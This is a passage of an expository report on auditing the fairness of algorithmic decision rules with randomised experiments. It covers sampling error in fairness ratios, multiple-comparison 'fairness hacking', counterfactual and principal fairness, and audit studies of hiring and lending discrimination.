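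These ratios were also unstable in the original experiment. Women's donation rate ranged from 56% to 89% of men's across the four coupon groups, even with 11,000 people in each. The messages probably didn't differ enough to explain this range. For the four groups combined, the ratio was 75%, considerably higher than the 62.8% reported for random messaging. Part of this difference may arise because the score cannot exceed 100%, so any chance imbalance lowers it. Random messaging should have a treatment fairness of 100%, for example, but it scored between 94.9% and 98.3% in the two experiments. Chance could lower outcome fairness much more, because it depends on far fewer people.

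The treatment fairness results are stronger because they do not depend on the small number of donations. For gender, the score also rose each time Enouen and colleagues removed more of the term, as expected if the term caused the imbalance.

The conflict between equal treatment and equal outcomes also looks real. Changing the thresholds moved outcome fairness by almost 22 points, about three times the unexplained variation between the neural network's scores, and in the direction expected from the donation rates. The exact shape of the surface and the ranking of the algorithms are less certain. The best-supported finding is that the gap between men and women did not originate in the learned rules, since it appears both under random messaging and among people who received no message.

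No later study appears to have applied the full framework to another experiment. Some researchers have measured both kinds of fairness together in other settings. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) evaluates housing allocation rules by the share of each group that receives housing and the share that has a good outcome, and compares them with the decisions officials made. But those decisions were not random, so the evaluation relies on statistical models of what would have happened under a different allocation.

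## Sampling error in fairness estimates

The blood bank's data covered 60,000 people, yet Enouen and colleagues reported that their neural network's outcome fairness score for gender was 62% in one set of results and 57% in another. Random assignment makes a group's estimated average unbiased, but the estimate can still be too noisy to use. Fairness estimates are especially prone to noise because they use only people whose assignment in the experiment matches the rule's decision, split those people into groups, and measure a rare outcome.

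### From 60,000 participants to 75 successes

Suppose an experiment treats a random half of 60,000 people, and an auditor evaluates a rule that selects half of them. There are equal numbers of women and men, and 1% of treated people have the good outcome. Outcome fairness uses only the people whom the rule selects and the experiment treated:

| | People |
|---|---|
| Participants | 60,000 |
| Matched subset | 30,000 |
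| Matched people whom the rule treats | 15,000 |
| Of these, in each group | 7,500 |
| Successes in each group | 75 |

A count of rare events varies by about its own square root, so 75 successes could easily have been 66 or 84. To find the effect on a ratio, statisticians usually work with its logarithm, which turns proportional errors into errors that add up. If the two groups have a and b successes, the standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is about

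SE = √(1/a + 1/b).

The formula leaves out a small correction that matters only when successes are common. It treats the logarithm as normally distributed, so the ratio itself has a log-normal distribution. If the rule is perfectly fair and the true ratio is 1, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The standard error is √(1/75 + 1/75) = 0.163.
2. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or 0.32.
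3. Converting back from logarithms gives e^(−0.32) = 0.73 and e^(0.32) = 1.38.

An auditor could therefore find that women's success rate is 27% below men's, or 38% above it, when the true rates are identical.

Treatment fairness is much easier to measure. The auditor can run the rule on all 30,000 people in each group, and the rule selects half of them. The 95% range for the ratio of the two groups' selection rates is then about 0.98 to 1.02.

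### Why a fair rule scores below 100%

Enouen and colleagues invert any ratio above 100%, so errors in opposite directions can no longer cancel out, and every error lowers the score of a fair rule.

If the true ratio is 1 and the standard error of its logarithm is σ, the average inverted score is

2 · e^(σ²/2) · Φ(−σ),

where Φ(−σ) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −σ. With σ = 0.163, this gives 2 × 1.013 × 0.435, or about 88%. If developers use four fifths of the participants to train the rule and only a fifth to evaluate it, each group has 15 successes, and the average score of a perfectly fair rule falls to about 76%.

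Such a rule would fall below the 80% mark by chance about 17% of the time with 75 successes per group, and 54% of the time with 15. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, caution that the mark is not a legal rule. The mark is also meant for comparing selection rates, which are usually far from zero. In their example, an organisation selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, a ratio of 74%. Applying the same mark to outcomes that only 1% of people have makes chance failures much more likely.

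The bias grows with the number of groups. If the auditor divided the same 150 successes among six age bands, the lowest success rate would typically be only about 60% of the highest, even under a perfectly fair rule. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising gaps between groups, including the ratio of the highest value to the lowest, and found that all of them exaggerate the true gaps.

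Standard methods for calculating confidence intervals do not necessarily correct this downward bias. The bootstrap, a common method, draws many new samples from the data and recalculates the result for each one. This resampling adds to the noise already in the data, so it pushes the inverted score down a second time. In the example with 75 successes per group, a fair rule's average score would fall from 88% in the original data to 84% in the resamples.

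Lum and colleagues demonstrated the problem by simulating 100 groups of 50 people and a model that was equally accurate for every group. The true variance in accuracy between groups was therefore zero, but none of the ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals from 1,000 simulations contained zero. After they subtracted the variance expected from the original sampling and the bootstrap resampling, 99.7% of the intervals did. They also tested the correction on US census records, using a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. Judged by the ordinary intervals, the share of high earners the model correctly identified appeared to differ by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

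With two groups, a simpler solution is to report the ratio with its interval and without inverting it, so that the same group is always in the numerator. In the example, the uninverted ratio is only about 1% too high on average. An auditor who finds 66 successes among women and 84 among men would report a ratio of 79%, with an interval from 57% to 109%. The inverted score would also be 79%, but without an interval it would look like evidence of unfairness.

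A difference in percentage points is another good, unbiased choice. It should keep its sign, because taking the absolute value introduces the same bias as inverting a ratio. If both success rates are 1%, the 95% range for the difference is about 0.3 percentage points either way. Comparing the groups' gains from treatment is harder, because each gain is a difference between treated and untreated people. The 95% range for the difference in gains is about 0.45 points either way, which is larger than the gain of roughly 0.4 points that the texts produced in the original blood-donation experiment.

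### How many participants an audit needs

To estimate the ratio with a standard error of 5%, the auditor needs 800 successes per group, because √(2/a) = 0.05 when a = 800. This design needs 800 participants for each success per group, so the experiment would need 640,000 people. Even then, a perfectly fair rule would have an average inverted score of 96%.

An auditor who only wants to know whether a rule clears a threshold may need fewer people or many more, depending on how close the rule is to it. In *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) consider organisations choosing the best policy among those that keep the gap between groups within a set tolerance. They show that when the tolerance is close to the critical value, the amount of data needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between the two, so halving the distance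 quadruples the sample needed.

The same relationship applies to the blood bank's kind of audit. Suppose the auditor wants an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that women's success rate is more than 80% of men's:

| True ratio | Successes needed per group | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 250 | 200,000 |
| 90% | 890 | 710,000 |
| 85% | 3,400 | 2.7 million |

With 60,000 participants, an auditor usually could not show that even a perfectly fair rule meets the threshold. Failing to show that a rule is unfair is equally weak evidence that it is fair.

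Liu and colleagues recommend choosing the fairness measure, the tolerance and the sample size together, because measures that would approve the same policies can need very different amounts of data. For example, a hospital can estimate average waiting times using data from all its patients, but its estimates of extreme waits depend on only a few of them. The blood bank might count how many people book an appointment instead of how many donate. If bookings were ten times as common as donations, the audit would need about a tenth as many participants. However, equal booking rates would not guarantee equal donation rates.

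### Choosing the best of many rules

Developers can test hundreds of rules in a mock experiment at no extra cost, which encourages them to search for one that looks fair. The rule that looks fairest is then likely to be one that sampling error happened to make look fairer than it is.

Suppose a developer tests 20 rules, all with a true ratio of 75% and the same standard error as before, 0.163. Each rule has about a 12% chance of an inverted score of 90% or more. If their errors were independent, the chance of at least one rule scoring this well would be 1 − 0.876^20, or 93%. The developer could then present that rule as a success, although it is no fairer than the other 19.

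Rules that differ only in their cut-offs select many of the same people, so the errors in their scores are correlated. A grid of 400 rules might combine 20 cut-offs for women with 20 for men, so that all 400 scores are calculated from only 40 success rates. Searching this grid is therefore less misleading than searching 400 rules with independent errors, but it still favours rules that score well by chance.

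Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, show how much a fairness estimate can depend on the random division of data into training and test sets. They trained four types of model on mortgage data from Boston, using a method intended to equalise approval rates between men and women, and repeated this with ten random divisions. Logistic regression was the least fair on average, with a gap of 20 percentage points, compared with 9 to 11 points for the others. But on one division its gap was only 6.7 points, which made it look like the fairest of the four. A company could report only the result from that division, either by accident or to avoid looking for a better model.

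*Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) describes the same difficulty from a legal perspective. It finds that a fairer alternative to an existing algorithm can almost always be identified in retrospect on a fixed population, but it is harder to tell how the alternative will perform on people outside that population.

The most direct remedy is a fresh hold-out, a set of participants whose data played no part in training or choosing the rule. The auditor must use it only once, because choosing the best of several rules on it would recreate the problem. Estimates from a small hold-out are also noisy. With 15 successes per group, a rule with a true ratio of 75% would score 90% or more about 17% of the time. Cross-fitting would use more of the data but, as explained earlier, it does not evaluate a single rule.

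Black and colleagues also recommend that developers document all their analyses and register their fairness tests in advance. Outsiders can then see how many rules the developer tried, which they need to know to judge how impressive the best one is.

The alternative to a hold-out is a set of simultaneous intervals, wide enough that all of them contain their true values with 95% probability. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) treats the search for a favourable result within one fairness measure as a multiple-comparisons problem and suggests adjusted intervals as one remedy. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of rules. For 20 rules, each interval must extend 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96. If the best-looking rule had a measured ratio of 100%, its interval would run from 61% to 164%.

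Better methods account for the overlap between rules. Li and Imai (2023), in *Statistical Performance Guarantee for Subgroup Identification with Generic Machine Learning*, rank an experiment's participants by a score and estimate the gain from treating the top 5%, the top 6% and so on. Their confidence band covers every possible cut-off at once, so it stays valid even if an analyst chooses the cut-off after seeing the results. They advise choosing the cut-off with the highest lower limit instead of the highest estimate, which avoids small groups with large but unreliable estimated gains. In an example with 2,500 people, the bands were on average 39% to 46% wider than ordinary intervals for groups of at least 5%. Offsetting this extra width would take about twice as many participants.

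Li and Imai's method also works for other outcomes, so an auditor could use it to compare success rates between groups. A 97.5% band for women and another for men would together cover the success rates at every pair of cut-offs with at least 95% confidence. The scores would have to come from other data.

Similar methods exist for auditing one rule across many groups. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) uses the bootstrap to calculate lower limits on disparities that hold for all groups at once. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests several methods in simulations that divide 1,000 people into 26 groups. It applies a correction that limits the share of false alarms among flagged groups. One of its tests detected more violations than the standard t-test, especially when outcomes were skewed.

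Using a model's predictions in place of missing outcomes to avoid this noise can make a decision rule look better than it is. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no rule could produce more employment than random assignment. Evaluations using predicted outcomes still showed gains of about 60%. An optimised rule tends to choose the cities for which the model's predictions are too high, and evaluating it with the same kind of model repeats the error. Training a second model on separate data does not reliably solve this, because both models may make the same mistakes.

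Weighting on a held-out part of a randomised trial has been called the gold standard, despite its noise. Developers can account for this noise when they train a rule. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) looks for rules that balance expected value against the chance of showing a statistically significant improvement in the later test.

### Designs that protect small groups

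The calculations so far assumed equally sized groups. If women were only 10% of the 60,000 participants, they would have 15 successes and men 135. The standard error would rise from 0.163 to 0.272, and the 95% range for a fair rule would be 0.59 to 1.70. Almost all of the standard error would come from uncertainty about women.

Recruiting 30,000 women and 30,000 men would restore the original precision. Without over-recruiting the smaller group, the experiment would need about 167,000 people to achieve this. Over-recruiting does not bias the comparison, because the auditor calculates each group's average separately.

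Some newer designs adjust an experiment while it is running. Liu and colleagues' method collects more samples for comparisons that are hard to settle because two policies perform almost equally well or a gap between groups is close to the tolerance. In their tests on simulated call centres and emergency departments, the method used the sample much more effectively. The method suits simulations best, because an organisation can rerun a simulated policy for any group as often as it likes.

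*Fairness-Aware Design for Contextual Experiments* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for live experiments that look for the best treatment for each subgroup. As participants arrive, the algorithm estimates how well each treatment is working and which assignments would identify the best treatments fastest. It then assigns treatments at random, with probabilities that give every treatment at least a minimum expected share of every subgroup. The experiment stops when the evidence is strong enough.

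The minimum shares require more participants. Gan and colleagues prove that the theoretical requirement grows by a factor of at most one over the smallest share, which is 100 for a share of 1%. The increase was much smaller in their simulations with ten subgroups, ten treatments and a minimum share of 1%:

| Design | Average participants | Average worst shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
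| No minimum shares | 115 | 0.81 |
| Minimum shares for the whole population only | 34 | 0.83 |
| Equal shares | 179 | 0.47 |
| Gan and colleagues' design | 170 | 0.48 |

The shortfall is the largest amount by which any treatment missed its minimum share in any subgroup. The new design needed 48% more participants than the design without minimum shares. It needed 5% fewer than the design with equal shares, which protected the subgroups about as well.

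These experiments are too small to show that the design would produce enough data for a fairness audit. With 170 participants and 100 combinations of subgroup and treatment, each combination had fewer than two people on average. Gan and colleagues also tested the design on records of Covid-19 trials, but two of the shortfalls they report there are 1.24 and 1.18 points. A shortfall from a minimum share of one point can't be larger than one point.

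The guarantees can also give small subgroups little protection. A minimum share of 1% means only two people in a subgroup of 200, and Gan and colleagues' error bound depends on this number, the subgroup's size multiplied by the share. The limit on wrong conclusions applies to an average weighted by subgroup size, so with a limit of 5%, the experiment could choose the wrong treatment every time for a subgroup that makes up 5% of the population, provided that it was always right about everyone else.

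An organisation that plans to audit rules later can set a minimum number of treated and untreated people in each group, based on the number of successes it will need. If it also uses an adaptive design, it should record every assignment probability, because auditors will need them to weight the results.

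## Fairness questions that randomised treatment cannot answer

More participants would reduce the sampling error in a fairness audit, but even a perfectly run experiment on millions of people would leave two questions open. The first is whether the rule selected the same share of the people who would have benefited in each group. The second is whether a given person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. To answer either question, an auditor would have to compare the same person under two conditions, only one of which can be observed.

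### Did the rule reach the people it could help?

One common way to assess the fairness of predictions is to compare true positive rates between groups. For a lender, the true positive rate is the share of people approved among those who would repay. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes an equivalent for interventions, where the people who ought to be selected are those who would do better with treatment than without it. If the outcome is yes or no, these people are the responders.

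Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, define the rate as

TPR(s) = P(D(X) = 1 | Y1 > Y0, S = s),

which is the share of responders in group s whom the rule treats. It differs from the gain from treatment, which an experiment does identify, because the gain covers only the people whom the rule selects. A training programme could help its older trainees as much as its younger ones and still turn away most of the older people it could have helped.

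Kallus and Zhou prove that this rate is generally impossible to identify, even with data from a randomised experiment. Suppose that 60% of people succeed with treatment and 40% succeed without it. Many mixtures of the four kinds of people fit these figures, including these two extremes:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed either way | 40% | 0% |
| Succeed only if treated (responders) | 20% | 60% |
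| Succeed only if not treated | 0% | 40% |
| Fail either way | 40% | 0% |
| Success rate with treatment | 60% | 60% |
| Success rate without treatment | 40% | 40% |

A treatment could help 20% of one population and harm nobody, but help 60% of another and harm everyone else. An experiment could give the same results in both populations, because it measures only how many people succeed with treatment and how many succeed without it. It doesn't show how many would succeed either way.

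This uncertainty also affects the assessment of a rule. Suppose that a group contains two equally common types of people, that both types have a success rate of 60% with treatment and 40% without it, and that the rule treats everyone of the first type and nobody of the second. If 20% of the first type and 60% of the second are responders, the rule reaches 25% of responders (20 out of every 80). If the shares are the other way round, it reaches 75%. If both men and women fit this description, the rule might reach 75% of responders among men and 25% among women, or the reverse, and the experiment would produce the same data.

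### Assuming that treatment never harms

Kallus and Zhou's way out is to assume that treatment never turns a success into a failure. The average effect in any set of people then equals the share of responders among them, because no losses cancel out the responders' gains. The rate becomes

TPR(s) = P(D(X) = 1 | S = s) · E[Y1 − Y0 | D(X) = 1, S = s] / E[Y1 − Y0 | S = s].

An auditor can calculate what share of the gain from treating a whole group would come from the people the rule selects. It is the share of the group selected, multiplied by the average gain among those selected and divided by the average gain in the whole group. The auditor can estimate all three quantities from an experiment.

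In the invented blood-bank results used earlier to compare fairness measures, the rule would text 1,000 of 2,000 women and 800 of 2,000 men. Texts raised the donation rate by 10 percentage points among the selected people of each sex, and by 7 points across everyone of each sex. If texts never put anyone off donating, each sex had 140 responders. The rule would reach 100 of the female responders (71%) but only 80 of the male responders (57%), even though its texts work equally well for the women and men it selects.

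An experiment can refute the assumption, by showing that treated people of some type do worse than untreated people of the same type, but it cannot confirm it. Kallus and Zhou consider the assumption reasonable for many interventions that give people an extra benefit or service, but even then a job-seeker might miss a vacancy while attending a training course, or a donor might find a text irritating.

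They therefore also calculate how much the answer could change if treatment harmed at most a certain share of people with any given features. For a fixed average effect, each person harmed implies an additional responder to balance the loss. The rate is highest if all these additional responders are among the people whom the rule selects, and lowest if they are all among those it leaves out. For the blood bank's rule, treating all the selected people of one sex as alike, and likewise those left out, the ranges are:

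| Largest share of people put off by a text | Women responders reached | Men responders reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71% | 57% |
| 1% | 67–73% | 53–59% |
| 2% | 63–75% | 49–62% |
| 3% | 59–76% | 45–63% |

The bank can conclude that the rule reaches a larger share of women responders if it is confident that texts put off no more than 2% of people. If the limit is 3%, the ranges overlap and the bank cannot draw that conclusion. In the real blood-donation experiment, the donation rate was 0.71% without a text and 1.13% in the four coupon groups, so the share of responders could be from 0.42% to 1.13%.

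### Job training in France

Kallus and Zhou applied these methods to an experiment that randomly assigned French job-seekers to a public training programme, a privately run one or neither. Their comparison of the public programme with the control group covered about 7,950 people, 3,385 of them in the programme. The average effect was 2.3 percentage points.

The study used half the data to predict how much each person would gain, and the other half to evaluate rules that offer places to everyone whose predicted gain is above a cut-off. The results were averaged over 50 random splits. Among responders (people who would benefit from a place), nationality and gender made little or no difference to the chance of an offer, but people over 26 were up to 10 percentage points less likely to get one than younger people. The predictions were also more likely to rank a younger person who would not benefit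 above an older person who would than to make the opposite mistake.

The age gap is suggestive, but the evidence for it is limited. If the programme harmed nobody, an effect of 2.3 points implies only about 180 responders in the experiment and 90 in each half of the data. Averaging over many splits reduces the influence of any one split, but not of chance in who took part in the experiment. With so few responders, the estimated rates are also very sensitive to the possibility of harm, and Kallus and Zhou's ranges were wide. Their analysis also did not account for differences in assignment probability between regions, although their model included region as a feature.

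Even a well-established gap would not be enough to decide what the programme should do. Kallus and Zhou give two reasons why training might help one group less than another. Employers might discriminate against its members, so training does not get them hired. Or its members might prefer occupations where the main obstacle is a lack of skills, so help finding vacancies makes little difference. The first reason is more troubling, but an experiment that only randomises training may not distinguish between them.

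An auditor who cannot identify the responders can consider need instead of benefit. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) examines how often people receive treatment among those who would fare badly without it, using the Covid-19 drug Paxlovid as its example. Need depends only on Y0, the outcome without treatment, so in a randomised experiment the auditor can take the untreated participants who had the bad outcome and count how many of them the rule would have treated. The measure suits a new drug, for which doctors may not know who responds best, but it also counts people whom the treatment could not have helped.

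### Principal fairness

Imai and Jiang's criterion, principal fairness, uses all four kinds of people instead of only separating responders from everyone else. A decision satisfies it if people of the same kind have the same chance of being selected in every group:

P(D = 1 | Y0, Y1, S) = P(D = 1 | Y0, Y1).

Imai and Jiang illustrate this with 1,000 imaginary arrestees, where D = 1 means detention:

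| Kind of arrestee | Group A | Group B | Share detained in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (offends either way) | 150 | 100 | 80% |
| Backlash (offends only if detained) | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| Preventable (offends only if released) | 140 | 160 | 50% |
| Safe (offends in neither case) | 150 | 200 | 20% |

The judge detains 50% of group A and 44% of group B, but treats people of the same kind equally. The rates differ because group A contains more dangerous people and fewer safe ones. For the same reason, the judge detains 66% of those in group A who would offend if released, compared with 62% in group B. A measure based only on Y0 would show this gap, although principal fairness holds.

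In a real court, nobody would know the numbers in this table. Imai and Jiang's formulas for estimating the detention rates assume that detention never causes a crime, which rules out the backlash group. Because of this assumption, an auditor who applied the formulas to the example, even knowing the true crime rates under detention and release, would estimate that 29% of safe people in group A and 25% in group B are detained. The true rate is 20% in both groups. To test how much the assumption matters, Imai and Jiang propose repeating the analysis with different ratios of backlash to preventable people.

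Principal fairness is also defined using the potential outcomes as they are. If discrimination by employers means that training would help fewer people in one group, a programme can select fewer people from that group and still satisfy the criterion. Imai and Jiang acknowledge that the criterion may inherit historical biases in this way, and that fairness between groups may not guarantee fairness to individuals. They have applied it to a trial of a pretrial risk score, which the next section describes.

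### Would the decision have been the same in another group?

For a decision rule, Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness, given in words earlier, requires that

P(D_{S←s} = 1 | X = x, S = s) = P(D_{S←s′} = 1 | X = x, S = s)

for all features x and all groups s and s′. Here D_{S←s′} is the decision that a person would have received if they had belonged to group s′, allowing for every effect of group membership on their features. Both sides of the equation concern the same people, who in fact belong to group s and have features x.

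Randomising texts cannot settle whether the blood bank's rule meets this definition. Suppose that men on the bank's list have given blood more often than women, and that the rule selects everyone with at least three past donations. Being a man may lead people to donate more, perhaps because clinics turn away more women for being underweight. Or the bank may have recruited many of its regular donors at a factory where most of the workers were men, in which case gender itself might have had no effect on anybody's record. If Mei had been a man, she might have qualified for a text under the first explanation but not under the second. Both explanations can fit the bank's records equally well, including the results of the experiment, because the coin toss came after any effect of her gender on her donation history.

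A causal model fills this gap with equations for how group membership and unobserved background factors produce each feature. Suppose, for example, that the number of past donations equals 1, plus 1 for men, plus a personal inclination to donate. Kusner and colleagues calculate a counterfactual in three steps:

1. Infer the background factors from what is known about the person. Mei has donated twice, so her inclination is 1.
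2. Change the group in the model from woman to man.
3. Recalculate the features. As a man, Mei would have donated three times.

The rule therefore would not text Mei, but would if she were a man, so it is not counterfactually fair. A rule based on her inclination would be counterfactually fair. More generally, Kusner and colleagues prove that a rule is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that group membership does not affect.

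A rule can be unfair to a group even if it does not use group membership. "Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to prefer them. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. The insurer would overcharge them even if it did not know their race. If the relationships are linear, including race in the model solves the problem, because the insurer can then separate the effect of race on the preference for red cars from the effect of aggression.

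All these conclusions depend on the equations, which an experiment could not fully test even if it could randomise gender. It would show the range of donation histories among men and among women, but not which history a particular woman would have had as a man. For the same reason, experiments cannot identify individual responders, and, as Silva points out, models can agree on every experiment but disagree on fairness.

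### Ranges instead of a single answer

An analyst who is unsure of the equations can calculate a range of possible answers. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, start with a diagram of which variables may affect which others, based on patterns in the data and background knowledge. Their algorithm then samples many complete models that fit the diagram and the data, and reports the range containing 95% of the results.

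They tested the method on COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts to predict whether defendants will reoffend. For a woman charged with a misdemeanour who had at most two prior offences, the chance of a high score would have been 8 to 47 percentage points higher if she had been a man. For a woman charged with a felony who had more than two prior offences, it would have been 2 to 41 points lower. These ranges indicate the direction of each effect but are too wide to estimate its size precisely.

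For race, they concluded that COMPAS satisfies Kusner and colleagues' definition, although African-American defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score. This conclusion follows entirely from the diagram, which has no causal path from race to the score, so the method attributes the whole gap to common causes of race and the score. A diagram in which race affects a person's criminal record could lead to a different conclusion. Rho and colleagues use such a diagram to introduce the method, explaining that judges may be stricter with defendants of some races.

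### Is counterfactual fairness just equal treatment rates?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness amounts to the much simpler requirement that a rule treat every group at the same rate. In this report's terms, that is a treatment fairness score of 100%.

The first part of their argument is that a counterfactually fair rule must treat all groups at the same rate if the background factors, such as the inclination to donate, have the same distribution in every group. Auditors could then reject a rule with unequal treatment rates without building a causal model. But these distributions may differ. Imai and Jiang give an example of a feature that group membership does not affect, although people with high values are more likely to belong to one of the groups. A rule that treats everyone above a cut-off on this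 feature is counterfactually fair, yet it treats 84% of one group and 36% of the other.

The second part is that any rule with equal treatment rates becomes counterfactually fair if the analyst declares its output to be the background factor. Silva replies that labelling a quantity as a cause does not make it a real one. Suppose the bank compares each donor's history with the average for their own sex, and texts everyone more than one standard deviation above it. If histories follow a bell curve in both sexes, the bank will text about 16% of women and 16% of men. Mei is 1.2 standard deviations above the average for women, so she gets a text. If people would keep the same rank within their sex, she would also get one as a man. If a person's histories as a woman and as a man are unrelated, she would have only a 16% chance.

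Silva is right that equal rates do not establish counterfactual fairness, but Rosenblatt and Witter explicitly considered cases where the analyst can freely choose the causal model. Their result is a good reason to distrust an organisation that writes the model for its own audit, because the organisation could pass with any rule that has equal treatment rates.

### Is the question well formed?

A more basic objection is that it makes no sense to imagine changing a person's race while keeping everything else the same. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) uses a job applicant's résumé to explain the difficulty. If race is partly a matter of social norms about names, education and work, then changing a Black applicant's race to white also changes what it means that he is called Jamal or went to Howard, a historically Black university. There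 may be no clear line between the features that are part of race and those that race affects.

*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) concludes that looking for a counterfactual effect alone cannot detect discrimination. Calling an action discriminatory both describes and condemns it, so a theory of discrimination must explain what the social categories are and how people morally should be treated given those categories. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that counterfactual fairness may be compatible only with the view that race and gender are biological attributes.

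Some defenders of causal models narrow the question to the effect of changing how others perceive a person's race, one component of race, or a signal of it such as a name. Mossé and colleagues instead treat race as a high-level description of many lower-level features. They compare race to the redness of objects that a bird has been trained to peck. A red object may be crimson or scarlet, and it can be changed to blue only by changing its particular shade. Similarly, changing a person's race in a model means changing some of the features that constitute it. The analyst has to specify which ones, and others can dispute the choice.

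This convincingly answers the claim that the question is meaningless, but it leaves much of Kohler-Hausmann's objection unanswered. Two analysts who disagree about what race consists of can reach different verdicts on the same rule, and Mossé and colleagues accept that choosing between definitions requires moral judgement. Courts cannot avoid the issue. In a 2020 ruling on sex discrimination at work, the US Supreme Court described its test as one that "directs us to change one thing at a time".

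Silva thinks a more fundamental criticism is that a counterfactually fair decision may not help the person who receives it. For example, prejudice in the local community may make a business owner more likely to default on a loan. A lender using a counterfactually fair prediction would not count this disadvantage against the owner, but the owner would still be more likely to default. Silva suggests that governments or charities could share the cost of failure. An experiment that randomised loans would be valuable because it would show how such borrowers fare with and without a loan.

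### Audit studies

Audit studies randomise what a decision-maker is told about a person, for instance by changing the name on a job application. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés that were identical except for the name. Résumés with White-sounding names such as Emily and Greg received 50% more invitations to interview than those with Black-sounding names such as Lakisha and Jamal. According to *Testing discrimination in practice*, a textbook chapter, the advantage was equivalent to eight more years of experience.

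In the chapter's interpretation, such studies test blindness, that is, whether a decision-maker directly uses a sensitive attribute. They do not generally test counterfactual fairness, because researchers keep the rest of the application the same. If being Black had affected where a real applicant lived or went to school, and employers used that information, the résumé study would miss the effect and so may underestimate discrimination. It is also unclear exactly what a name signals. Employers might have inferred that applicants with white-sounding names came from richer families, although Bertrand and Mullainathan provide evidence against this explanation.

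Many researchers treat the effect of perceived race as equivalent to "disparate treatment", a legal category of discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) point out that this equivalence matters because, if it holds, studies that measure the effect could establish or discredit claims of discrimination in court.

In face-to-face studies, it is difficult to decide what to keep the same across testers. In the 1990s, Ayres and Siegelman sent 38 testers to bargain at about 150 car dealerships. The testers followed a script, wore similar clothes and arrived in similar rented cars. Dealers' final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than those to white men. The researchers did not try to remove differences in accent. The chapter's justification is that accent is part of how people understand race. A researcher who disagreed would have designed a different experiment and might have found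 a different gap.

Another design avoids these choices by randomising whether the decision-maker can see the attribute. A journal editor, for example, can randomly send some papers to reviewers with the authors' names and others without, then compare how women's papers fare with and without names. The editor uses gender only to group the papers, as in a mock experiment.

An auditor can check whether an algorithm is blind to group membership by changing the group on a record and running the rule again, so this check does not require an audit study. Data from audit studies can, however, help with algorithms that learn from human decisions.

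### Training hiring algorithms on audit data

In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) used an audit study of age discrimination in which researchers had sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers invited 19% of the applicants aged 29 to 31 to interview, compared with 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. Sariola and colleagues trained algorithms to predict these invitations, as a company might do to automate its hiring, and had each algorithm select the top 16% of applicants for interview.

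They measured fairness by the rate of false positives, which are applicants the algorithm would invite but employers did not. A higher rate for young applicants suggests that the algorithm favours them. This measure is weak because it assumes that the employers' decisions were correct. If employers rejected good older applicants because of their age, an algorithm that invites them will appear to make mistakes.

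An analyst cannot tell from ordinary hiring records how much of a gap in invitations is due to discrimination and how much to differences between applicants. In an audit study, researchers construct the résumés to make the age groups comparable, so a fair process should invite both at the same rate. Sariola and colleagues used a model to estimate how much being young raised each applicant's chance of an invitation. They then changed some young applicants' invitations to rejections and some older applicants' rejections to invitations until the two rates were equal.

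They compared this repair with a common method that deletes rejected older applicants from the training data until the invitation rates match. The results for one type of algorithm, a random forest, were as follows:

| Training data | Decisions used for testing | False positive rate, young minus older (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | +3.8 |
| Some rejected older applicants deleted | Original | −3.1 |
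| Some rejected older applicants deleted | Repaired | +4.2 |
| Repaired | Repaired | +1.7 |

Deleting records seemed to have overcorrected, leaving an algorithm that favoured older applicants when judged by the employers' original decisions, but the same algorithm still favoured younger applicants when judged by the repaired ones. The remaining gap was 9.5 points with a neural network. Training the random forest on repaired data reduced its gap from 4.2 to 1.7 points, with a small loss in accuracy.

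The reversal of the gap is a strong warning against testing an algorithm on the biased decisions it learned from. The evidence that the repair works is weaker, because the same procedure produced both the training data and the standard for judging the result. The published procedure also changes the rejections of the older applicants for whom being young would have made the least difference, although the explanation implies that it should choose those for whom being young would have made the most.

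No procedure could identify with certainty the applicants whom employers would invite only if they were young. With invitation rates of 19% for young applicants and 14% for older ones, the share of such applicants could be anywhere from 5% to 19%, for the same reason that an experiment cannot reveal the share of responders. The audit study shows that employers discriminated by age on average, but not which decisions would have changed if the applicant's age had been different.

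## Experiments that randomise advice or algorithms

A mock experiment needs records of treatments assigned at random, which courts, hospitals and lenders seldom have. A Wisconsin judge cannot decide at random whether to release someone, because the judge must by law consider the risk of a missed court date or a new crime, along with factors such as ties to the community. A doctor who thinks one treatment is better for a patient will not want to choose at random, and a lender that made loans at random would expect to lose money on many of them. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, add that humans still make many important decisions, partly to preserve human agency and accountability.

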